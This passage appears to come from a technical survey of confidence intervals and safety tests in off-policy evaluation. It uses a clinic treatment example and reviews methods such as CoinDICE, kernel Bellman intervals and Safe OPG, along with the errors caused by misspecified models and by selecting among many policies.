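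One also cannot tell from the log how large the weight class has to be. If the class stopped at 1.4 for mild and 4.4 for severe patients, just short of the true weights, the interval for "new for all" would be [0.54, 0.68] and would miss the true value. If the class extended to 1 and 6, the interval would be [0.44, 0.68]. If it included all non-negative weights, the interval would be [0.20, 0.80], which is certainly valid but of little use.

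If the doctors never gave the new treatment to severe patients, the true weights would not exist, so the interval would have to rely on the value functions. If these can depend on severity and the weights for mild patients are suitable, the interval is [0.40, 0.90], the range that follows from the log without any model. Jiang and Huang prove a general version for finite problems in which some states have unlimited data and the others have none. With unrestricted value functions, the lower bound is the policy's value in a model where every unseen state gives the lowest possible reward forever, and the upper bound assumes the highest.

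A single record can make the interval too narrow. If the log contained one severe patient on the new treatment, and that patient recovered, unbounded weights could let that patient represent all severe cases, and the interval would shrink to about 0.90. The theory so far assumes exact averages, so with a finite log the interval must also allow for sampling error.

### CartPole

Jiang and Huang tested the interval on CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They changed the rewards to depend on the pole's angle and added noise to the motion. The behaviour and evaluation policies came from the same trained Q-function but chose actions with different amounts of randomness. Neural networks represented both the value functions and the weights. Most results used 200 trajectories and were averaged over ten runs.

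With a small value network, the minimax was the lower of the two numbers, which indicates a misspecified value class. Enlarging only the network reversed the order, as the theory predicts. The order was also reversed when the evaluation policy differed greatly from the behaviour policy, which makes the weights hard to represent.

The interval was much shorter than one from an earlier method, which took a point estimate and added its worst-case error on both sides. Jiang and Huang prove that their interval is never longer than the older one when both use the same classes. The size of the difference in the experiment is less informative, because they allowed very large weights to keep the optimisation stable. The older interval's length grows in proportion to the limit on the weights, and they did not tune that limit for the older method.

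With small samples, the interval often missed the true value. The clinic example shows one reason. With value functions that ignore severity, the lower bound is the highest result over all predictions c. In a finite log, c no longer cancels exactly, so maximizing over c favors whichever value happens to raise the result. If c can be anything from 0 to 1, the computed lower bound for "new for all" exceeds 0.50 in about 72% of large logs, and with 1,000 records it is about 0.02 too high on average.

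Jiang and Huang repaired the interval with a bootstrap. They resampled the log 20 times, computed an interval from each resample, and kept the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. The resulting intervals contained the true value in all ten runs and were only moderately longer than the originals, especially with large logs. Ten runs are a small test, though, because a method that fails 10% of the time has about a one in three chance of succeeding in all ten.

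Making the optimisation work with neural networks also required loosening it, by letting the weights depend on the reward and next state as well as on the state and action. In Taxi, a task with 2,000 states where the original version could be run for comparison, the loosened version gave a wider interval even with plenty of data.

### Kernel Bellman intervals

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, build the allowance for sampling error into the interval itself. They discard the value functions that are inconsistent with the logged data and use the lowest and highest policy values among the rest as the interval's endpoints.

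The test for a candidate q starts from its temporal-difference errors εᵢ, one for each logged record, and computes

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ εᵢ · K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · εⱼ,

where xᵢ is the state and action of record i, and the kernel K measures how similar two such pairs are. Unlike in the squared temporal-difference error, almost all the products combine two different records, whose noise is independent and averages out. With unlimited data and a suitable kernel, the statistic is zero only for the true Q-function.

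With a finite log, the true Q-function still passes the test with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold is

λ = 2ℓ · ( √( ln(2/δ) / n ) + 1/n ),

where ℓ is the largest size that a single product can have. The lower bound is the smallest policy value among the functions in the class that pass. It is an exact bound and doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities. Since the argument needs the test to be reliable only for the true Q-function, it also extends to logs of dependent steps.

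The guarantee holds only if the value class contains the true Q-function, whatever the weight class. Suppose the clinic knows the shares of mild and severe patients and uses the simplest kernel, which is 1 for two records with the same severity and treatment and 0 otherwise. The value functions again ignore severity, and δ is 0.05.

| Records | Lower bound for "new for all" (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|
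| 1,000 | 0 |
| 42,000 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 |
| More than about 320,000 | No function passes |

With 1,000 records, every prediction from 0 to 1 passes, so the bound is valid but useless. From about 42,000 records the bound is too high to be valid, and with 100,000 it is high enough that the clinic would switch. The analyst can't detect the error from the output until there are about 320,000 records, when no function in the class is consistent with the log and so the class must be wrong.

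A value class that depends on severity would give a valid lower bound of only 0.26 with 100,000 records. The threshold comes from a Hoeffding inequality, which is loose here, as it was for importance sampling. A better kernel might help.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving a puck up a hill. They represented the Q-function as a weighted sum of features, with ten features and 20 episodes by default, and averaged the results over 50 trials. On the pendulum task, the interval shrank as the data grew and still covered the true value. It was also narrower with fewer features, because it was computed over a smaller set of functions. They point out that using fewer features increases the risk of misspecification. A narrow interval can therefore mean either that the logged data are informative or that the function class is too small.

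The same test can check a Q-function estimated by another method. If the Q-function fails, the procedure finds the smallest correction that makes it pass. The correction must also come from the chosen class, so it can't add distinctions that the class can't represent.

### CoinDICE

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gives each of the n logged records an equal share of the data, 1/n, and then considers all small changes to these shares. The changed shares can be at most ξ/n from the original ones on a standard measure of distance between distributions. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest maximin of L(w, q) that these changes produce. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

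Like the bootstrap, CoinDICE changes how much each record counts. But the bootstrap repeats the optimisation for every resample, while CoinDICE solves only two optimisations, one for each end of the interval. For a simple average, CoinDICE gives approximately the textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

The interval is approximate. Dai and colleagues also derived a finite-sample correction, but they found it conservative and used the approximate version in their experiments.

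Dai and colleagues' theory assumes that the features describing the value functions are rich enough to represent the true Q-function. If they aren't, the centre of the interval is too high. Dai and colleagues bound this error at twice the largest error of the best value function in the class. The error is upward because of the reversal, since unrestricted weights make the weight class correct and the maximin is then the upper end of the valid interval.

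At the clinic, the valid interval with all non-negative weights and value functions that ignore severity was [0.20, 0.80]. CoinDICE with the same classes would therefore converge to 0.80. Its 95% interval from 1,000 records would run from about 0.76 to 0.84, although the true value is 0.50. This error is larger than that of the misspecified model alone, which predicts 0.68, because the search for weights puts the weight on the mild patients. Computing both the minimax and the maximin would have revealed the problem.

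Subtracting the limit on the error would make the bound valid, but the analyst doesn't know how far the best value function is from the true one. For the clinic, the limit is 0.60, which would lower the bound from 0.76 to 0.16.

Dai and colleagues tested CoinDICE with sufficiently rich function classes on a two-armed bandit, the Frozen Lake grid and Taxi, generating 200 logs for each setting. Its intervals were narrower than those based on importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the intended level. The advantage was larger in Frozen Lake and Taxi, which involve many steps.

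The test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, used a neural network with one hidden layer and only 25 trajectories. To account for the network's approximation error, Dai and colleagues replaced the true policy value with the median prediction of many networks trained on logged data when they measured coverage. If all these networks shared a bias, an interval could contain the median and still miss the true value. Coverage fell short even by this measure, and they attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of the optimisation.

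### How much a small misspecification can grow

A value class that is only slightly wrong can still lead to a large error in the estimate. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, study this problem for value functions that are weighted sums of features. Their approximation factor is the error of the estimated value function, given unlimited data, divided by the error of the best function in the class. This factor can be 1 in ordinary regression, where the analyst can recover the best function, but it can be much larger when there are several decisions.

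Many of their results concern least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which looks for the function whose temporal-difference errors are uncorrelated with the features. LSTD can also go wrong in the earlier two-state example, where fitted Q-evaluation diverged. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and functions in the class assign them the values θ and 2θ. If the true values are 0 and 0.01, the best function in the class is wrong by at most 0.0033. With γ = 0.83, LSTD returns θ = −0.245, which gives an error of 0.50 in the second state's value, about 150 times as much.

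Here LSTD solves the equation (2.5 − 3γ)θ = −0.00245. At γ = 0.83 the coefficient of θ is only 0.01, so any error on the right-hand side is multiplied by 100 in θ. At γ = 5/6 the coefficient is zero and the equation has no solution.

This error is avoidable because the log covers both states, so an analyst could estimate their values by counting. The table shows the best any method can achieve. The factors with σ or σ′ are correct up to constants in the difficult cases where they are large.

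| What the log contains | Factor for the average error over logged states | Factor for the largest error over all states |
|---|---|---|
| Every state, fully recorded | 1 | 1 |
| Every state, but only its features | √(1 + (γb/σ)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| Possibly not every state | √(1 + (γb/σ)²) | 1 + (1 + γ)/σ′ |

Here b is large if logged states often lead to states that are rare in the log, and σ is small if the LSTD equations are close to having no unique solution. σ′ is a version of σ that depends on the scale of the features. LSTD achieves the factors that contain σ or σ′. In the last row, the optimal factor is the same whether the log records the states in full or only their features.

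The factor 2/(1 − γ) arises because two environments can produce the same log. Suppose a clinic logs single visits by patients whose records all look alike, and 99% of the logged visits score 1 and the rest 0. In one environment, every visit scores 1 with probability 0.99, so with γ = 0.9 the value is 9.9 for every patient. In the other, a patient's first visit always scores 1, later visits always score 0, and 99% of the logged visits are first visits. The value is then 1 for a new patient and 0 for a returning one.

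The class can only assign the same value to every patient. One such value is exactly right in the first environment, so a method that is accurate there must return 9.9. In the second environment, the best constant is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for both kinds of patient. Returning 9.9 there is off by 9.9 for a returning patient, almost 20 times as much. This nearly matches the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 here and would be 200 with γ = 0.99.

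These factors apply to the whole value function, and the error in the policy value can be smaller if errors in different states cancel. A small factor for the average error over logged states does not guarantee a small error in another policy's value. With a single decision, γ is effectively zero, so this factor is 1. The clinic's misspecified model is therefore the best of its class for the logged patients, but its bias for "new for all" is still 0.18.

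### Can an interval be valid when both classes are wrong?

Jiang and Huang end by asking whether an interval could always be valid and have a length that depends on how wrong the classes of value functions and weights are, or whether this can be proved impossible. The range from the lowest to the highest possible return is always valid, but it is no shorter when both classes are right. A useful interval would have to become short in that case without the analyst specifying that the classes are right.

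This is impossible if the log records only features, because the two environments then produce the same log. An interval that is always valid must contain both 9.9, the value in the first environment, and 1, the value for a new patient in the second, so its length is at least 8.9. But the first environment needs only one state, which makes constant values and constant weights both exactly right. The interval must therefore be long in the first environment, although neither class is misspecified.

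The same problem arises in the clinic if the method summarizes the log using only functions that ignore severity. Half of the patients received the new treatment, and 68% of those recovered. A clinic where severity affects neither the doctors' choices nor recovery could produce the same figures, and the value of "new for all" there would be 0.68. A short interval around 0.68 would contain the policy's value in that clinic but miss it in this one.

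The argument doesn't apply once the method uses the severity column. With two severity groups and enough records in each, the analyst can count recoveries in each group and doesn't need a restrictive class. This case is the first row of the table of factors, where the factor is 1.

The difficult cases are logs that record states in detail but almost never contain the same state twice, as in intensive care. The analyst then has to treat different patients as similar, and the function classes determine which ones. Logged data can show that some of these choices are wrong, as they eventually did in the kernel test, but only if the method tests for differences that the classes leave out. Jiang and Huang's interval requires at least one class to contain the truth. They warn that this condition is unverifiable and that users should not take such intervals at face value.

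## When an overestimated bound is unsafe

A lower bound that exceeds the true value does harm only when someone acts on it. The usual rule is to adopt the new policy if its lower bound exceeds the current policy's value, and otherwise keep the current policy. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, applies this rule and returns "No Solution Found" if its candidate policy fails the test.

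### Two ways to decide wrongly

A clinic that follows this rule can still adopt a worse policy or reject a better one. A valid bound limits only the risk of adopting a worse policy. If the new policy's value is no higher than the current policy's, any bound that exceeds the current policy's value also exceeds the new policy's value, which happens with probability at most δ.

In the clinic example, current practice has a value of 0.55, and each mistake results in five fewer recoveries per hundred patients. The table shows how often the clinic would adopt each policy based on a nominal 95% bound from the model that ignores severity and from the complete model.

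| Records | "New for all" (worse), model without severity | "Standard for all" (better), model without severity | "New for all" (worse), complete model | "Standard for all" (better), complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 0.7% | 3% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 0% | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 76% |

More data improve both decisions with the complete model, but with the misspecified model they make the decision about "new for all" worse, because the bound rises towards 0.68. With about 70 records or more, the clinic is more likely than not to switch to the worse treatment. It also almost never adopts the better one.

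If the clinic switches and keeps counting recoveries, it will soon learn that the model was wrong. About 50 of the first 100 patients will recover, almost four standard errors below the 68 that the model predicted. Showing that the new policy is worse than the old one takes longer. A typical 95% upper bound on the new recovery rate falls below the old rate of 0.55 only after about 270 patients, and by then 13 or 14 fewer patients will have recovered than under the old policy.

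The table uses 0.55 as the known value of current practice, but the clinic has to estimate that value. Suppose the clinic estimated it from an independent sample as large as the log and ignored the sampling error in that estimate. For a policy exactly as good as current practice, a 95% importance-sampling bound with the variability of the "new for all" estimate would then pass the test in about 8% of cases instead of 5%.

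A better method is to bound the difference directly by averaging (ρ − 1) · r over the log, where ρ is the importance weight and r is the outcome. For "new for all", this difference has a standard deviation of 0.74 per record, compared with 0.87 for the weighted outcome alone, so the comparison is more precise even though the clinic doesn't know the current value. Taking differences doesn't remove any of the misspecified model's bias of 0.18, because that model is unbiased for current practice.

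### Overestimates that change nothing

With 100 records, the misspecified model's bound for "new for all" exceeds the policy's true value in 86% of logs, but it exceeds the current value in only 63%. In the 23% of logs where it exceeds only the true value, the clinic still makes the right decision.

With a long log, a biased model leads to the wrong decision only if its bias is larger than the gap between the two policies' values. For "new for all", the gap is 0.05. If the doctors gave the new treatment to 53% of mild and 47% of severe patients, the bias would be 0.018. With 10,000 records, most of the bounds would then be invalid, but the clinic would still almost never switch. With enough records, the clinic would wrongly switch once more than about 58% of the patients on the new treatment were mild cases.

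An overestimated bound for a policy that really is better doesn't change the decision either. If the bound for "standard for all" were 0.70, it would be invalid, but the clinic would still be right to switch. But it would be wrong to promise an insurer that 70% of patients will recover. Someone who plans a budget or has to meet a fixed standard needs a valid bound, not just one on the correct side of the current value.

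Hanna and colleagues use this distinction to defend the weighted doubly robust bootstrap, whose estimates are close to the behaviour policy's value when the log is small. This bias raises the lower bound if the evaluation policy is worse than the behaviour policy. They call the bias a problem for evaluation in general but "harmless" when the only goal is to determine whether the evaluation policy beats the behaviour policy, because an estimate pulled towards the behaviour policy's value should not exceed it.

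The argument requires the behaviour policy to be the one in use now. A log from an older, better policy can pull the estimate above the current policy's value. The evaluation policy must also give some probability to every logged action. "New for all" does not, so its self-normalised estimate starts from 0.68 instead of 0.55. In about 17% of ten-patient logs, everybody who received the new treatment recovered. The estimate and the bootstrap bound are then both 1, and the clinic switches to the worse policy. With 20 patients, this happens in about 3% of logs.

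### Bounds too loose to approve anything

A clinic that never switches policies avoids every harmful switch, but its patients keep receiving a policy that it could have improved. For a typical 95% bound to show that "standard for all" is better, the clinic needs about 480 records with the complete model and about 2,250 with ordinary importance sampling. It needs about 7,800 with Maurer and Pontil's inequality, which gives an exact bound. A clinic that waits for the exact bound treats about 7,300 more patients under current practice than one that uses the complete model, and about 365 fewer of those patients recover than would have under "standard for all".

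A very loose bound therefore harms people too, although nobody can point to a decision that harmed them. This doesn't justify using whichever method gives the tightest bound. The complete model is safe here because its class contains the truth, and the clinic can't assume that.

Proposing smaller policy changes can lead to more approvals from the same data. Thomas and colleagues searched only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and chose the size of the change by cross-validation. On the mountain-car task, this reduced the number of trajectories needed for approval under the exact bound from 900 to 400.

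### Choosing among many policies

Suppose an analyst computes 95% lower bounds for 20 policies from 20 independent logs, and each bound has exactly a 5% chance of being too high. The chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Bounds computed from a single log are usually correlated, which changes this figure, but it is generally still above 5%.

An analyst who picks the policy with the highest bound is likely to pick one whose bound is too high. If all 20 policies have the same value and the estimates are independent and normal, the highest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. A 95% bound subtracts only 1.645 standard errors, so the highest bound is still too high on average. For 20 policies that are each as bad as "new for all", with 100 records per log and the complete model, the chance that at least one passes the clinic's test is about 20%,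 compared with 1% for a single policy.

Selection also favours policies whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the 20 policies all have the same value, but the model's biases for them vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero. If the sampling errors are as large as in the complete model, the policy with the highest estimate has an average bias of about +0.05 with 100 records and +0.09 with 10,000. The bias is larger with more records because sampling error, which mostly determines the choice in small logs, shrinks until the choice depends almost entirely on bias.

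One of two standard remedies is a union bound, which divides the error probability among the candidates, so that 20 policies get 0.25% each. The chance of any error is then at most 5%, whether or not the bounds are independent. Under the normal approximation, the analyst subtracts 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.645, and needs about 1,400 records instead of 480 to approve "standard for all" with the complete model. The count must cover every policy the analyst could have chosen, including those tried informally and dropped. A program that searches over continuous parameters has infinitely many candidates, so simple division no longer works.

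An analyst can instead split the log and test a single candidate once on the held-out part. This gives a tighter bound than a union bound over many policies, but it is valid only if the analyst accepts the result. If the candidate fails and the analyst tests another on the same records, selection can again make the bound too high.

Even careful designs do not always follow this rule. Thomas and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that discards its test data after each approved change, but in their experiments they ran a version that keeps the data. The old test data had already influenced which policy ran next, and so which candidates came later. They expected the resulting error to be small compared with the slack in their exact bound. That is plausible, but it is less reassuring for the bootstrap, which they also used and which has little slack.

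Neither remedy corrects a biased model. The misspecified model's typical bound for "new for all" exceeds 0.55 in both cases. It is still 0.62 with 1,000 records and a union bound over 20 policies, and it is 0.65 again with a fresh log of 1,000 patients treated by the same doctors.

A test that doesn't rely on the model can catch its mistake. The analyst can use the model to choose a candidate policy, then evaluate that policy by importance sampling on fresh records, using the doctors' known treatment probabilities. With 1,000 such records, "new for all" would pass in about three logs out of 10,000. A small randomised trial of the chosen policy would also work and wouldn't depend on the treatment probabilities in the log.

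### Unsafe recommendations that passed the test

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, studied a case where selection and missing data combine. A recommender system must decide when to show new items, which do not appear in its log. They built a simulator from public film ratings, with 800 films that the existing policy could recommend and 200 new ones. They varied the existing policy's quality from worse than random to nearly optimal, with 30 runs at each of seven levels.

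They trained new policies with a reward model that predicts from a film's features whether a user will like it. One version used the predictions unchanged. For a "conservative" version, they trained the model to give lower predictions for films drawn at random, which is meant to avoid overestimating uncertain choices. They then tested the 210 policies from each version on 50,000 separate records and passed a policy if its estimated value exceeded the existing policy's average reward.

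The published table's labels for its two error rates are confusing. The stated null hypothesis is that the new policy is as good as the old one, and the alternative is that it is better, so approving a policy that isn't better would be a Type I error. In the discussion of the direct method, however, the "Type II" rate is the share of unsafe policies that pass. The figures below use that meaning.

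| Test | Unsafe policies passed, ordinary training | Unsafe policies passed, conservative training | Safe policies rejected, ordinary training | Safe policies rejected, conservative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 72% | 47% | 19% | 21% |
| Importance sampling | 10% | 32% | 78% | 42% |

The direct method passed every unsafe policy. When the existing policy was nearly optimal, it showed people films they were likely to enjoy, and the ordinary reward model predicted that the new films would do just as well, but they did worse. The doubly robust test can't correct this overestimate because the log contains no outcomes for new films. Importance sampling in effect gives these films a reward of zero, which helps to explain why it rejected so many safe policies. Kiyohara and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to high variance.

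These tests compared point estimates, so they don't measure how lower bounds would have performed. For the direct method, using lower bounds would probably have made little difference. Rewards are 0 or 1, so with 50,000 records the allowance for sampling error in the average prediction is at most about 0.004. The existing policies had values between 0.20 and 0.29, and where the existing policy was best, the ordinary method's policies fell short of it by about 0.05 on average. A bootstrap that refitted the reward model would subtract more, but it would still have no data on the new films.

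Separate test records were also of limited use because the tests may have reused the reward model that guided the training, as the paper's notation suggests. If so, the training had already selected for policies whose value this model overestimates, and new records of old films can't correct that.

Kiyohara and colleagues propose Safe OPG, a training method that improves the policy using the reward model but checks its safety with the truncated importance-sampling bound on another part of the log. The policy must keep at least 95% of the existing policy's value. The table shows the learned policies' average value relative to the existing policy's, and how many of 30 runs fell below 95%.

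| Existing policy | Ordinary training: average value | Runs below the limit | Safe OPG: average value | Runs below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1.42 | 0 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Random | 1.02 | 2 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Best | 0.81 | 30 | 0.98 | 0 |

Safe OPG prevented the large losses where the existing policy was good. Where the existing policy was bad (the first row of the table), Safe OPG's caution gave up most of the possible gain, since ordinary training improved on that policy by 42% without a single violation. Safe OPG also recommended hardly any new films. A bound is still useful because nobody knows in advance which row applies.

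Conservative training was no substitute, because although it rarely broke the limit when the existing policy was good, it broke it in 17 and 19 of 30 runs at two of the levels where the existing policy was worse than random. According to Kiyohara and colleagues, lowering the predictions for uncertain films made the method overconfident about mediocre films it already had data on. Pessimism about missing data makes a lower bound safer, but training on pessimistic predictions can still produce a bad policy.

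Safe OPG's guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the stated confidence is exact only if the test data are independent of the policy. During training, the method checks the bound on the same test records after every update, up to 10,000 times, and uses the result to set the strength of its safety penalty, which then shapes the policy. The test records affect the policy only through the penalty's strength, a single number, so their influence may be slight, and none of the 210 runs violated the limit.

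To recover some of the lost gains, Kiyohara and colleagues deploy several policies in turn and let later ones fall below the limit by as much as earlier ones exceeded it. With five deployments, the system showed more new films, and five of 210 runs fell below the limit, the worst at 94% of the existing policy's value. The guarantee now covers the average over all deployments. At the clinic, with a limit of 0.55, a first round of "standard for all" at 0.60 would leave enough margin for an equally long second round of "new for all" at 0.50. The average would meet the limit, but patients in the second round would be worse off than under current practice. That is hard to defend, though a similar drop may be acceptable for films.

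### A budget for the mismatch

The bounds so far assume that the future resembles the log. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption fails. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, address the problem in stock control, where demand changes over time. In each period, a language model writes candidate ordering rules as short programs. The system replays each candidate on past demand, calculates how much money it would have saved compared with a reference rule, and approves it only if

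average saving − allowance for sampling error ≥ ξ.

Here ξ is the largest amount by which the expected saving from deployment in the coming period could differ from the expected saving in replay. If the sampling allowance is valid, an approved rule has an expected replay saving of at least ξ. Its expected saving in deployment can be lower by at most ξ, so it can't be negative. If no candidate passes, the system uses the reference rule.

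The same budget, if large enough, could cover the bias of a wrong model. At the clinic, the model that ignores severity predicts a gain of 0.13 from "new for all" with unlimited data, but the true change is a loss of 0.05, so the model is off by 0.18. With any budget below 0.13, the clinic would eventually approve the switch, because the sampling allowance shrinks to zero as the log grows. A budget of 0.18 would prevent this, but to choose that number the clinic would already have to know roughly how wrong its model was.

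A shop is in a better position because it makes new stock decisions every month and can compare past replay savings with what happened afterwards. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating ξ from such past mismatches, among other methods. The clinic has never given everybody the new treatment, so it has no past mismatches from which to estimate ξ for that policy.

InvEvolve accounts for selection with a union bound. With 60 candidates, five standard rules and the rule from the previous period, it makes up to 125 comparisons. At 95% confidence, this widens the sampling allowance by about half compared with a single comparison. Among the rules that pass, the system deploys the one with the highest upper bound. This optimistic choice is safe if all the intervals hold at once, because every rule that passes is then at least as good as the reference.

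The candidates are not fixed in advance, and this is the weak point. The language model writes each new rule based on the past demand and how its earlier attempts performed on it. The evaluation program also tunes each rule's settings on the same history before reporting its cost, so each comparison already uses the best of many versions. A union bound over 125 comparisons therefore doesn't cover all the rules this process could have produced. The theory deals with this by assuming that the intervals remain valid during the search. The standard rules receive the same tuning, which offsets some of the optimism but not necessarily all.

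Huang and colleagues tested the system on 30 synthetic and 30 retail cases. Over the following 30 days, it beat the best of the five standard rules in 25 of the synthetic cases and 20 of the retail ones. These results show that the search finds useful rules, but they don't measure the error rate of the safety test, which compares a candidate with one reference rule. The experiments also used practical estimates for ξ and the sampling allowance in short histories.

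The retail cases also depend on a model of demand, because a shop's sales records understate demand when an item has sold out. Huang and colleagues used a statistical model to reconstruct the missing demand, and the test periods come from the same reconstructed series. If that model is wrong, the replay and the test share its error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### A certificate from a network that predicts bounds

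In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) do not model the environment. They study buses that follow a fixed route but may detour to pick up passengers on request. They aim to provide a "deploy-or-not certificate" for each new detour policy, based on the truncated importance-sampling bound.

That bound is slow to compute and hard to optimise directly, so the method learns to predict it:

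1. Record trips under the current policy, whose action probabilities are known.
2. Create many slightly altered policies, and discard those that differ too much from the current one.
3. Compute the lower bound of each remaining policy from the recorded trips.
4. Train a neural network to predict the lower bound from a policy's parameters.
5. Adjust the policy to raise the predicted bound, and stop when it has moved too far from the current one.

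The company would then run the new policy, record new trips and repeat the process.

In a simulated network with nine stops, Hi-CoLA raised the average number of passengers served per hour in the worst 5% of hours from 57.1 to 63.5. The best competing method reached 62.0, and Thomas and colleagues' algorithm reached 57.5. When the initial policy chose detours at random, Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4. Another test, based on a real Chicago bus route, was also a simulation.

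These are good results for a training method, but they don't establish the certificate. The method doesn't use a model of passengers and traffic, so no such model can bias the bounds in step 3. But the network in step 4 is itself a model, and its prediction is not a lower bound. Step 5 looks for the policy with the highest prediction, so it tends to find policies for which the prediction is too high. Limiting how far the policy can move keeps the importance weights stable and the network close to its training examples, but it doesn't remove this tendency.

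The method also computes all its bounds from the same recorded trips, and Kang and colleagues describe no separate test of the final policy. Even a network that predicted every bound perfectly would therefore not remove the selection problem. The operator could fix this by setting aside some of the trips before step 3 and computing the truncated bound for the final policy once, from those trips alone. If the trips are independent and the future resembles them, that bound would be exact even if the network predicted poorly.

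The risk of making the service worse accumulates over repeated updates. Kang and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic and guaranteed, but they use 90% confidence for each update. Even with a valid test each time, if ten independent updates each had a 10% chance of making the service worse, the chance that at least one would do so is 65%. To keep the total risk at 10%, the operator would have to test each of the ten updates at 99% confidence, which requires more recorded trips before every change.
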